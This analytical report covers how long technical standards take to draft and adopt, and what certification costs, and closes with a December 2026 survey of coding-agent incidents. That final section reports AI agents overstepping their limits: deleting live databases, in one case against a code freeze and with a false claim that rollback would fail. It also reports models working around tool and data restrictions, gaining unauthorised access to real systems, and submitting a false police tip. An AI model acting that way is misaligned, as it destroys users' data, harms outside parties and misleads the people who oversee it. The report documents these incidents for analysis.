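IETF documents that took longer tended to be cited more. The extra time may have improved them, but companies also argue more over standards they expect to matter, which could lengthen the drafting.

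Delay can also help a standard gain acceptance. An older theory by the economists Farrell and Saloner predicts that committees are slower than markets but more likely to get everyone to adopt the same thing. RTCA decided to revise the first DO-178 within about a year, which suggests that it was written too quickly. DO-178C's object-oriented supplement may have taken too long, since there is little sign that its last year of waiting for other documents improved it.

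### Faster routes to a published document

ISO and the IEC have lighter kinds of document for when a full standard would take too long. A technical specification covers work that is still developing or doesn't yet have enough support to become a full standard. A publicly available specification meets an urgent need and can begin as another organisation's text. NFPA's flowchart shows both reaching publication without the enquiry and approval votes.

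When a committee skips these votes, countries outside it never formally accept the document, so a regulator has less reason to assume its own industry agrees. The drafters also never hear objections that might have exposed a mistake. A committee with an existing text can instead send it straight to the enquiry vote, which keeps the wide vote but leaves less time for discussion.

The IETF's unendorsed documents took 595 days on average, about six months less than standards, which gives a rough idea of how much time a lighter route saves. Some authors used this route to publish an idea early and sought endorsement later, as with a method for managing network congestion. Others used it after their proposals failed to become standards. One proposal went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it as information only.

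Governments can write guidance even faster because they don't need a consensus. Guidance can have considerable force when a regulator controls approvals, as aviation's advisory circulars show, but elsewhere it is often weaker. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* offers manufacturers practical help, but following such advice doesn't give a company the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

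Groups of companies can also leave the formal bodies and write their own standard. They can exclude opponents, which makes agreement easier. Those left out may then refuse to use the standard, or a rival group may publish another. Simcoe cites a list of more than 400 standards organisations in 2009, and research suggesting that a company will look for the friendliest organisation whose approval still convinces customers.

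The EU is now trying to speed up the formal system. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission estimated that its October proposal would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission wants to set clearer deadlines, make more use of outside specifications, and let companies rely on interim documents before the full standard is ready. It could also write "common specifications" itself, which The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes as a back-up for when standards aren't ready.

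The same proposal would require standards bodies to include more small companies, academics and civil groups. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, organisations representing small businesses asked for stronger representation than the Commission had offered. Wider participation may well make standards fairer, but the IETF's experience gives little reason to think it will speed them up. Parliament and the EU's governments still have to approve the proposal, so a forecast for the next few years should start from six years rather than four.

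### The AI Act's missing standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as safety components in regulated products. The law sets general requirements and relies on harmonised standards for the detail.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, for standards for high-risk AI systems. It gave them 23 months, until April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, August 2025, which the Commission set when it revised its request in June 2025. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026.

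By then companies faced a law without the standards meant to explain it. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, with another year for AI built into products such as machinery. In May 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament amended the law, citing the missing standards as one reason. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, a delay of 12 months.

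The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement of its citation to 19 October. The other standards were still in development then, and those that remain unfinished in December 2026 have been under way for about three and a half years.

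These standards are very late by the Commission's schedule, but not compared with how long earlier standards took. If the average European standard takes six years, the Commission asked for a whole set on a new subject in about a third of that time. EN 18286 took much less time than average, but its subject, quality management, was one of the easier ones because other industries already had standards for it.

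The drafters also had to start writing detailed requirements before the law was finished. The Commission made its request 14 months before the final law appeared, while Parliament and the governments were still changing the text. Starting early may still have saved some time.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. Instead, it pointed companies to a code of practice, which it called comparable to harmonised standards. But the European Parliament's researchers note that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

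Speeding up the remaining work could create other problems. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the drafting more open. Outsiders have good reason to want this, because the standards will largely determine what the law means in practice. But publishing more drafts and records invites more comments, which committees already spend much of their time answering.

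### Purchasing, contracts and insurance

After a standard is published, someone with power over the industry has to require it, as governments can do when they buy products. The Orange Book became mandatory within the US Defense Department after 28 months, and the rule for Common Criteria products took about three years. But buyers can only require products that exist, and both schemes had to give vendors time to get their products evaluated.

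Private contracts can make a standard binding much faster. The clearest case is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which sets rules for merchants and other companies that handle card numbers. Visa, Mastercard and the other large card companies had separate security programmes, so a merchant that took several cards might have to satisfy several sets of rules. The card companies published a common standard in December 2004 and told large merchants to comply by the end of June 2005, an adoption lag of about six and a half months.

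The payment card industry's security standard binds shops through contracts, so no law was necessary. A shop takes cards through a bank, which has a contract with the card company. If the shop doesn't comply, the card company can fine the bank, and the bank can pass the fine on or stop handling the shop's payments. Few shops can afford to refuse cards. The largest shops have to get an annual assessment, while the smallest usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

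The card companies could move quickly because they wrote the standard and controlled the contracts. Merchants bore most of the cost and had no vote on the first edition. Car makers' supplier contracts work similarly, although each company sets its own terms.

Many large merchants missed the card industry's short 2005 deadline. In December 2006 Visa offered American banks $20 million in incentives and threatened them with monthly fines of up to $25,000 for each large merchant that still didn't comply. The card industry gave more notice for later changes. It published version 4.0 in March 2022 and made the last of that version's new requirements mandatory in March 2025. A forecaster who counts only the first six months would expect changes to take hold much sooner than they did.

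Insurers can also demand precautions, and charge more or refuse cover to customers who don't take them. American fire insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, because they were paying for the fires it caused. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many cyber insurers began asking whether customers used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

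An insurer's questionnaire can become nearly binding without any committee or regulator, because a company can lose its coverage over its answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack, arguing that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

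Insurers generally ask about a few precautions rather than a whole standard, and they need a record of losses to know which precautions matter. Insurance is a plausible route for making a standard binding on a new technology, but none of the standards timed in earlier sections first became binding this way, so they provide no adoption lag to use in a forecast.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's fixed deadline

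A law can set a binding date before the standard exists, which reverses the usual order. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from smart door locks to operating systems. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, says most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Reporting obligations took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

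The Commission requested standards for this law in February 2025, after legislators had finished the text. The table compares the two laws.

| Event | AI Act (high-risk systems) | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | 2021 | September 2022 |
| Final law published | July 2024 | November 2024 |
| Commission requests standards | May 2023 | February 2025 |
| First deadline for standards | April 2025 | August 2026 |
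| First standard published | October 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Request to first standard | 41 months | 21 months |
| Main duties apply | December 2027 and August 2028, after postponement | December 2027 |

The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* says that the first standard sets general principles for managing security throughout a product's life, and that more than 30 standards are in development. The first standard took about half as long as the first AI Act standard. The drafters had a settled law, and the wider series could build on existing security standards for radio equipment and industrial controls. They also published the most general part first, so 21 months is probably too short an estimate for the detailed standards.

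The first standard also lacks the legal effect that companies most want. IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* reported in November that there were no plans to cite it in the Official Journal. It expected citations only for the general standard on handling vulnerabilities and for standards covering particular products. A forecaster who counted the November publication as the start of harmonised standards would date that start too early.

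Many of the product standards are fairly advanced. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported in August that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had begun the approval process for 17 drafts covering products such as browsers, password managers and operating systems. The original deadline for product standards was 30 October 2026, and on 10 November the Commission extended it by three months.

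The timetable is tighter for the general standard on technical security measures. The committees have until 30 October 2027 to finish it, 42 days before the main duties apply. A company can't redesign, test and document a product in that time, so it will have to work from drafts and hope the final text doesn't change much.

When a standard is late, some companies may have to hire an outside assessor. The law lets the maker of a browser or password manager assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Without such standards, or an accepted substitute, an outside body must assess the product. If the browser standard came out late, every browser maker would need an assessor at about the same time.

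So far the EU has moved the committees' deadlines but kept the law's main date. With the AI Act, it eventually moved the law's date as well. On the original timetable, EN 18286 would have arrived 11 weeks after the first high-risk rules took effect, a negative adoption lag. The postponement changed this to a positive lag of more than 13 months. That figure reflects a political decision and is weak evidence of how quickly companies can adopt a standard.

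### What shortened and lengthened each stage

A good text to start from is the factor most often associated with fast drafting, but it doesn't guarantee it.

| Effort | What the drafters started from | Time to first publication |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | A finished European document | 20 months |
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | Related security standards and a settled law | 21 months |
| First AI Act standard | Quality management in other industries; law still changing | 41 months |
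| IEC 62304 | An American standard | About 5 years |
| ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 and German drafts | 6 years |
| Common Criteria | The Orange Book and ITSEC | 6 to 9 years |
| Aviation's machine-learning standard | No accepted method for the new technology | At least 6.9 years, unfinished |
| IEC 61508 | National work still in progress | About 13 years to the first parts |

The number of separate interests a standard had to satisfy probably affected drafting time more than the number of people who worked on it. The Common Criteria had to satisfy several governments, and IEC 61508 had to satisfy many industries. By contrast, at least 200 people wrote DO-178B in just over three years, and they all worked in or around aviation.

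Disagreement about the technology itself also adds years, as it did with DO-178C, and publishing several documents together lengthens the delay. The European committees have avoided some of that delay by releasing their standards one at a time.

Deadlines have a weaker record. The committees writing standards for the AI Act missed two, and those writing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act needed an extension. Both groups might have been slower without a deadline, but the date in an official request is poor evidence of when a standard will appear.

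Adoption was fastest where one organisation, or a small group acting together, controlled something the whole industry needed. The FAA, which controlled approvals, recognised DO-178B in six weeks, and the card companies, which controlled payments, demanded their standard in about six months. The Defense Department had to persuade its own armed services first, and the Common Criteria rule gave vendors two and a half years' notice. Adoption also slows when a standard requires products that nobody sells yet.

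When a law sets the date, predicting the adoption lag is no longer useful. A forecaster should instead estimate when the standard will appear and when the law will apply, and then consider what legislators would do if the standard came after the law. One precedent is the AI Act's postponement of 12 to 16 months. The Cyber Resilience Act will provide another by December 2027, whether or not its main date is postponed.

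## Pricing certification

When a law or a buyer requires products to meet a standard, makers must pay to show that theirs comply. The certifying authority's fee is usually a small part of the cost, and most of the rest goes to engineering, documentation and testing. Makers may also lose sales while they wait for a decision.

| Cost | Who bears it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Extra engineering | The maker | Stricter levels and larger programs |
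| The evidence file | The maker, sometimes with a consultant's help | Missing or outdated documents |
| The laboratory | The maker | The level, and how much of the product the laboratory examines |
| The authority's review | The maker through fees, or taxpayers | Complex products and poor reports |
| The wait | The maker in lost sales, buyers in outdated products | Too few reviewers |
| Repetition | The maker | Frequent releases |

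Published figures rarely cover all six costs, which is one reason they vary so much.

### Extra engineering

A 2009 study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated the cost of certifying a communications platform under DO-178B. It included industry figures for how many lines of code a project completes per day at each level. The last column applies those rates to a 10,000-line program.

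| Level | Lines of code per day | Days for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A (strictest) | 3 to 12 | 830 to 3,300 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 500 to 1,250 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 250 to 670 |
| D | 25 to 64 | 160 to 400 |

If the rates are per engineer, as such rates usually are, the level A program would take between 4 and 15 person-years. The ranges for levels A and B overlap, so a fast team at level A could finish before a slow one at level B. The study's other cost models gave lower estimates.

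These rates don't separate the cost of certification from the cost of writing good software, since careful engineers would have done some of the testing anyway. Records from LOCK, a secure operating system, come closer to separating the two. The US government commissioned LOCK to meet or exceed A1, the Orange Book's highest class, and the contract required auditable records of everyone's hours. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) uses those records to separate ordinary development from the extra work that high assurance required.

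| Part of LOCK | Ordinary hours | Extra hours for assurance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-critical software | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| All other work | 83,290 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

The extra work on the security-critical software consisted of writing mathematical specifications, proving that the design satisfied the security policy, and matching the specifications to the code. Smith thinks 58% is somewhat too high, because some of the planning and testing that the table counts as other work was for the security-critical software.

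LOCK's security-critical software had about 116,000 lines, so the team produced roughly nine lines per eight-hour day including the assurance work, or 14 excluding that work. The figure of nine lines falls within Eurocontrol's ranges for both A and B, though it leaves out system engineering and final testing.

Vendors' own figures for cost per line are useful only as leads. A company selling tools or advice can choose which work to count, and the figure also depends on how a line is defined. Smith's first count for LOCK included comments and blank lines, and he had to start again after colleagues found that the results didn't match their experience.

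LOCK cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992 and never completed an A1 evaluation. The developers had written the required documents, but feared that evaluators would demand expensive revisions or object to design decisions the government had already reviewed. Their company was new and struggling, so it gave the documents directly to customers instead. Uncertainty about the final cost can be as much of an obstacle for a small firm as the expected cost.

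### The laboratory and the evidence file

The best-known prices for Common Criteria evaluations date from October 2004. *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004) reported figures that the director of the American scheme had obtained from its laboratories.

| Assurance level | Cost of testing | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2, for products such as firewalls and routers | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
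| EAL4, for products such as operating systems | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

The director and the laboratories both had reason to choose favourable figures, because the director was answering critics who said evaluations were too slow and expensive, and the laboratories sold them. US consumer prices have risen by roughly three-quarters since then, so the EAL4 range would be about $500,000 to $1.3 million today. This adjusted range is not a current quotation, because the United States has since replaced broad evaluations with narrower tests.

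The durations also leave out the time vendors spend writing the required documents before testing can begin, which laboratory officials told GAO in 2006 took about six months on average. Adding this gives 10 to 12 months at EAL2 and 18 to 30 months at EAL4. GAO found that vendors counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while laboratories counted from signing the contract to finishing the tests. A forecaster comparing two schemes should check that both durations start and end at the same events.

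A Cisco manager quoted in Nextgov's *GAO*, a news report on the audit, said 10 to 18 months was common and six should be the maximum. The chief scientist of a testing laboratory said testing could take as little as two to four weeks, and that laboratories could evaluate a product while its maker was still developing it. His estimate assumes a well-prepared vendor, but one laboratory told GAO it had found errors in the documents of all 90 products it had evaluated.

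Vendors can make later evaluations cheaper by keeping their documents up to date. They can also reduce the cost by designing the product so that a few components perform all its security functions, because the laboratory may then be able to ignore much of the rest. They raise the cost when they ask the laboratory to examine features that no government buyer needs.

### FIPS 140 and its queue

The US programme for testing encryption has better public records. Its standard, FIPS 140, covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. US agencies have a strong reason to insist on a certificate because, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted without one counts as unprotected plain text.

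In 2026 NIST charges $16,000 to review a new module at the lowest of its four security levels and $19,000 at the highest. It adds $3,000 or $4,000 if a complex product or a poor report lengthens the review. A module that generates its own randomness for making keys needs a separate certificate for the source of that randomness, which costs another $5,500. The lowest-level fee has doubled from $8,000 in October 2019.

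Laboratories set their own prices. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market-research firm ABI Research, estimates that fees, testing and consultants for FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, can easily exceed $200,000 in total. NIST's lowest fee would be 8% of $200,000. The estimate is only a rough guide because the firm doesn't break it down. The paper's statement that modules wait almost two years before review also looks out of date.

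That was a fair description in 2024. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, from a consultancy that helps companies get certificates, reports that the government's part of the process took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. By early 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3, although NIST had been accepting submissions under it since September 2020.

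NIST responded in June 2024 with interim certificates for modules that laboratories had submitted before that year. The certificates last two years instead of five. They shortened the wait partly because NIST reviewed the modules less rigorously, and the testing laboratory atsec says they therefore provide less assurance.

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* pages, which archive NIST's public queue day by day, show where the time went for three modules that left it in spring 2026. These totals are minimums, because the archive may have missed the start of each wait.

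| Module | Days waiting for a reviewer | Days in review and answering comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go programming language | 200 | 144 | 344 |
| Intel network controller | 250 | 91 | 341 |
| Amazon security engine | 329 | 48 | 377 |

All three spent more than half their time waiting for someone to start. Lawlor (2025) described a similar pattern for the lowest level in an October conference talk, where a typical validation took about a year because of the queues but involved only two to four months of testing.

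The queue has since shortened. It held 217 modules on 10 August 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 181 on 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Only 13 of the modules shown on the November list were waiting for a reviewer, and nine of those had entered that stage within the previous five weeks. About 50 others were waiting for their laboratories to answer NIST's comments, so hiring more government reviewers would not by itself have advanced them.

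Certification still takes months. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic's laboratory had submitted a new encryption module on 19 May 2026 and that the company hoped for a certificate by the end of the year. By 30 November the module had been in the queue for 195 days, and NIST was still dealing with comments on it.

The wait for certification also affects buyers. On 21 September 2026 NIST moved certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. Agencies may use modules on that list only in existing systems. In July, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, had warned that some companies' replacement modules would not be ready. Those companies could keep the old module or switch early to a replacement that was not yet certified. FedRAMP told them to record either choice as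 an open vulnerability and said it could not help them decide.

### Hidden quality and who pays the laboratory

Certificates exist because buyers can't easily judge quality. *Certification and Evaluation*, by the Cambridge researchers Anderson and Fuloria, explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once those owners withdraw, almost every car left is a lemon and the price falls towards $1,000.

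Software buyers face the same difficulty. They can compare two coding agents on speed and price, but they can't see how carefully each company has tested its agent against attackers who hide instructions in files. A company that spends heavily on such tests has to charge more for a benefit its customers can't observe.

A certificate helps buyers tell careful makers from careless ones only if careful makers can get it for less. Suppose it brings in $600,000 of extra sales. A careful maker can earn it for $300,000, while a careless one would have to spend $900,000 because it must first fix its product. Only the careful maker will apply, so buyers can infer that a certified maker is careful. But if the careless maker can get the same certificate for $400,000 by having the laboratory examine only its best features, both will apply and buyers can't use the certificate to distinguish them.

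Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study which found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely as random sites to be malicious, for example by trying to install spyware. Dishonest operators had found it cheaper to buy the seal than to clean up their sites.

In Common Criteria evaluations, the vendor chooses the laboratory, negotiates the price and pays. Laboratories therefore depend on the companies they judge for income, and competition between them has sometimes lowered their rigour. In 2004 the American scheme's director said that every product it had evaluated had passed, and that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of them. Vendors could fix flaws during the evaluation or remove a faulty feature from its scope, so the pass rate is weaker evidence of leniency than it sounds.

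Government evaluators don't have the same financial incentive, but a government can't add staff as easily as a market can add laboratories. Orange Book evaluations by the NSA's centre often took two to three years, according to Anderson and Fuloria, and a vendor first had to find a government sponsor. The later scheme used private laboratories but still relied on its own validators to check the results. GAO found that the scheme lost about four government validators and six contractors in fiscal year 2005, and that replacements took 12 to 24 months to train. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation had risen from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006. A new scheme for coding agents would probably have the same shortage of trained staff at first, however much companies were willing to pay.

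Large companies also find certificates easier to afford, because the price depends on the product and not on how many copies its maker sells. At 2004 prices, an EAL4 evaluation would have cost 3% to 7.5% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, and less than 0.01% for one with sales of $10 billion. A Gartner analyst told Nextgov in 2006 that large vendors could spend millions on evaluations, but that firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million needed subsidies or lower prices.

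Companies can reduce this disadvantage by sharing a certified component. Anyone can build software with Go's encryption module, and Geomys, the company that takes it through validation, offers paying clients certificates for it in their own names. Small makers of coding agents could likewise share a certified component that controls what an agent may access. They would still have to pay for evidence about everything they built themselves.

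### When the product changes every two months

Suppose a company releases a new version of its coding agent every two months, and a full evaluation costs $300,000 and takes 12 months. If the company submits version 1 on the day of its release, the certificate will arrive on the day version 7 comes out.

If the company then submits version 7, version 1 remains the only certified version for another year, by the end of which it is 11 releases behind. If the company instead submitted every release, it would have six evaluations under way at any time and spend $1.8 million a year. Its newest certified version would still be six releases behind, because each evaluation takes a year.

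Checking only each release's changes helps much more. Suppose a laboratory can do this in one month for $50,000 once the company has its first certificate and has caught up.

| Approach | Cost per year | How far behind the newest certified version is |
|---|---|---|
| One full evaluation at a time | $300,000 | 6 to 11 releases |
| A full evaluation of every release | $1.8 million | 6 releases |
| A check of each release's changes | $300,000 | 0 to 1 release |

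Real schemes offer similar discounts. In 2026 NIST charges $5,500 to review an update to a certified module and $2,500 for several kinds of smaller change, compared with at least $16,000 for a new module. The American Common Criteria scheme also let vendors request a check of only the changes. Even so, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the approved list lacked the latest versions.

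The cheaper check works only if the laboratory can tell what a change affects. With ordinary software, engineers can often show that a new menu doesn't affect the encryption code. Retraining a coding agent's underlying model can alter its behaviour almost anywhere, so a laboratory might have to repeat most of its tests. A realistic price for checking a new model could therefore be much closer to that of a full evaluation.

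Go's developers dealt with the problem by separating the encryption module, which needs a certificate, from the rest of the language. They first shipped the module with Go 1.24. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 July update* (2025) explained that Go 1.25, due that August, would contain exactly the same module, so users could update everything else immediately.

But the developers eventually needed to change the module as well. By February 2026 they had released a new version with Go 1.26 while NIST was still reviewing the old one, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026). They couldn't submit the new version until its source of randomness received a separate certificate. The old version had its certificate by 6 May, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026). The new version had joined the queue in April, and NIST was still handling comments on it in mid-November.

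A company could divide a coding agent in a similar way. The software that limits which files the agent can open, which commands it can run and which websites it can reach might change only once or twice a year, even if the model changes every two months. A certificate for those limits would remain useful after a model update, but it would provide little evidence of whether the agent writes safe code, which is a large part of what many buyers want to know.

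### Whether AI makes evidence cheaper

Mathematical proof used to be one of the most expensive kinds of evidence about software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in work with its partner company Theorem, its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs in some of the libraries and fixed them before completing the proofs.

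A separate program can check each proof, so an evaluator doesn't have to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. Someone still has to read what the proof establishes. For one RISC-V library, it establishes that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs don't exceed a set size. This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it is a much narrower claim than the one proved for seL4.

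LOCK's records give a rough idea of how much labour a project could save by using AI. Its formal specifications and proofs took 37,581 hours, or 18% of the labour in Smith's main cost analysis. If AI had done all of this work with no human labour, the project would still have needed about 174,000 hours. AI can now write much of the ordinary code, tests and documentation too, so a similar project today could save far more in total.

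Proofs are likely to miss flaws in anything the mathematical model leaves out. Formal work found 68% of the security flaws the team detected in LOCK's most critical mechanisms. But in a later project that turned LOCK into a secure mail system, only 14% of all the flaws were of a kind formal methods could have caught. The others involved matters such as performance and availability, which the model did not describe. LOCK's team proved properties of the design. Tools that work on the code itself can catch more, but neither approach catches a gap in the requirements, such as the one behind the chemical reactor accident.

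AI-written proofs could save the most money on repeated analysis. When a library changes, its maker can ask the AI to repair the proof and then rerun the checker, which costs much less than paying specialists to repeat their analysis. A laboratory would then have a good reason to accept a check of the changes alone. This applies to conventional software, including the code a coding agent writes and the program that limits its access, but not to the agent's model, because nobody has a complete specification of how the model should behave.

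The laboratory's fee, the authority's review and most of the wait would remain. In Lawlor's typical case, eliminating the two to four months of testing would still leave eight to ten months. Cheaper evidence could also lengthen the queue by encouraging more companies to apply. NIST says that people at vendors, laboratories and its own programme already can't keep up with the number and complexity of encryption modules.

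NIST is therefore automating parts of the review. Its *Findings and Recommendations for Future Work* describes a new submission system that checks whether a report is complete and accurate, so laboratories can correct mistakes before a reviewer sees them. This should reduce the time laboratories and reviewers spend going back and forth over comments. Reviewers will still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and for coding agents they would first need a standard to judge it against.

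## Taking stock of coding-agent incidents and standards in December 2026

By December 2026, coding agents had deleted live databases at more than one company, and US agencies had published voluntary advice on handling incidents in which agents go beyond their instructions. No major standards body is known to have published a safety standard specifically for coding agents. Coding agents have reached at most one of the five milestones, the trigger, and which event counts as the trigger is debatable.

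### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, an order to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent's replies also wrongly stated that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

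The facts of the next case are disputed. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's Kiro coding tool change a system that customers used. The Decoder, citing a Financial Times story based on four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after Kiro deleted the system's environment in order to recreate it. Amazon blames incorrectly set access permissions and argues that any developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. The company says it received no customer enquiries about the interruption, and it denies a second outage that employees described to the newspaper. It nonetheless made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

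These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wrong permissions would explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it tried to fix a problem that way. A standard could address either the permissions or the agent's choice of fix, but permissions are much easier to specify and test.

A more serious incident occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to run their business. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy for testing) and had misused an access token with very broad rights.

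The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Tom's Hardware reported soon afterwards that the hosting company, Railway, had restored the data, apparently in full. The monitor's summary is AI-generated, so incident counts based on such entries need to be checked against later reports. Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, presents the loss as a problem that such safeguards can solve.

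A careless human administrator could have caused any of these losses, and the companies responded with precautions they might have taken against such a person. In Replit's case, the agent also acted against the user's explicit instruction, a problem that permissions alone don't cover.

### Unintended actions during tests

Anthropic's disclosures in the second half of 2026 mostly concern its own testing. One of them, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the open internet.

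Anthropic disclosed three of these cases on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth case, from January, which staff did not find until August. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic notified the affected parties, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new automatic monitoring that can stop a test and alert a person.

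A further Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder behaviour on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local agencies. In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should have stopped. In others, it worked around a restriction on data or on its own tools, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic's general explanation was "persistence", its word for working around an obstacle when a task can't be completed as given.

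Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing its training. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used it to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. They replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", whereas "minimal" was the developer's own assessment.

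That incident occurred during web browsing rather than programming, although coding agents use the same models and many of the same tools. Comparisons between companies can also mislead. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will seem to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Differences in how thoroughly the two companies searched could easily affect their incident counts more than differences in their models.

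### Which event was the trigger?

None of these incidents was as serious as the Therac-25 overdoses. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back.

NIST launched its agent standards initiative on 17 February 2026, before the PocketOS deletion and any of Anthropic's disclosures, so those events can't have prompted it. The Replit and Amazon cases came earlier, but NIST's announcement mentions neither. The reasons it gives are economic. Companies may hold back from using agents they can't rely on, and the market could split if agents don't work with one another or with outside systems. DO-178 began in much the same way, in response to a spreading technology rather than a particular accident. The trigger is therefore best recorded as the spread of agents during 2025, with the Replit deletion as an early and well-documented example.

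The incidents probably had more influence on what agencies did next. In October 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, three federal bodies published advice on this kind of event. Earlier accidents prompted the FDA and Congress to act faster than standards committees did, and that pattern seems to be repeating.

### The NIST initiative and its new name

The NIST centre that runs the initiative has had three names in two years. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes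 the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's use of "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use "AI".

Because the vocabulary has changed, a search for "AI agent" can now miss the most relevant of these documents. The initiative's duration should still be measured from its original start, despite the change of name.

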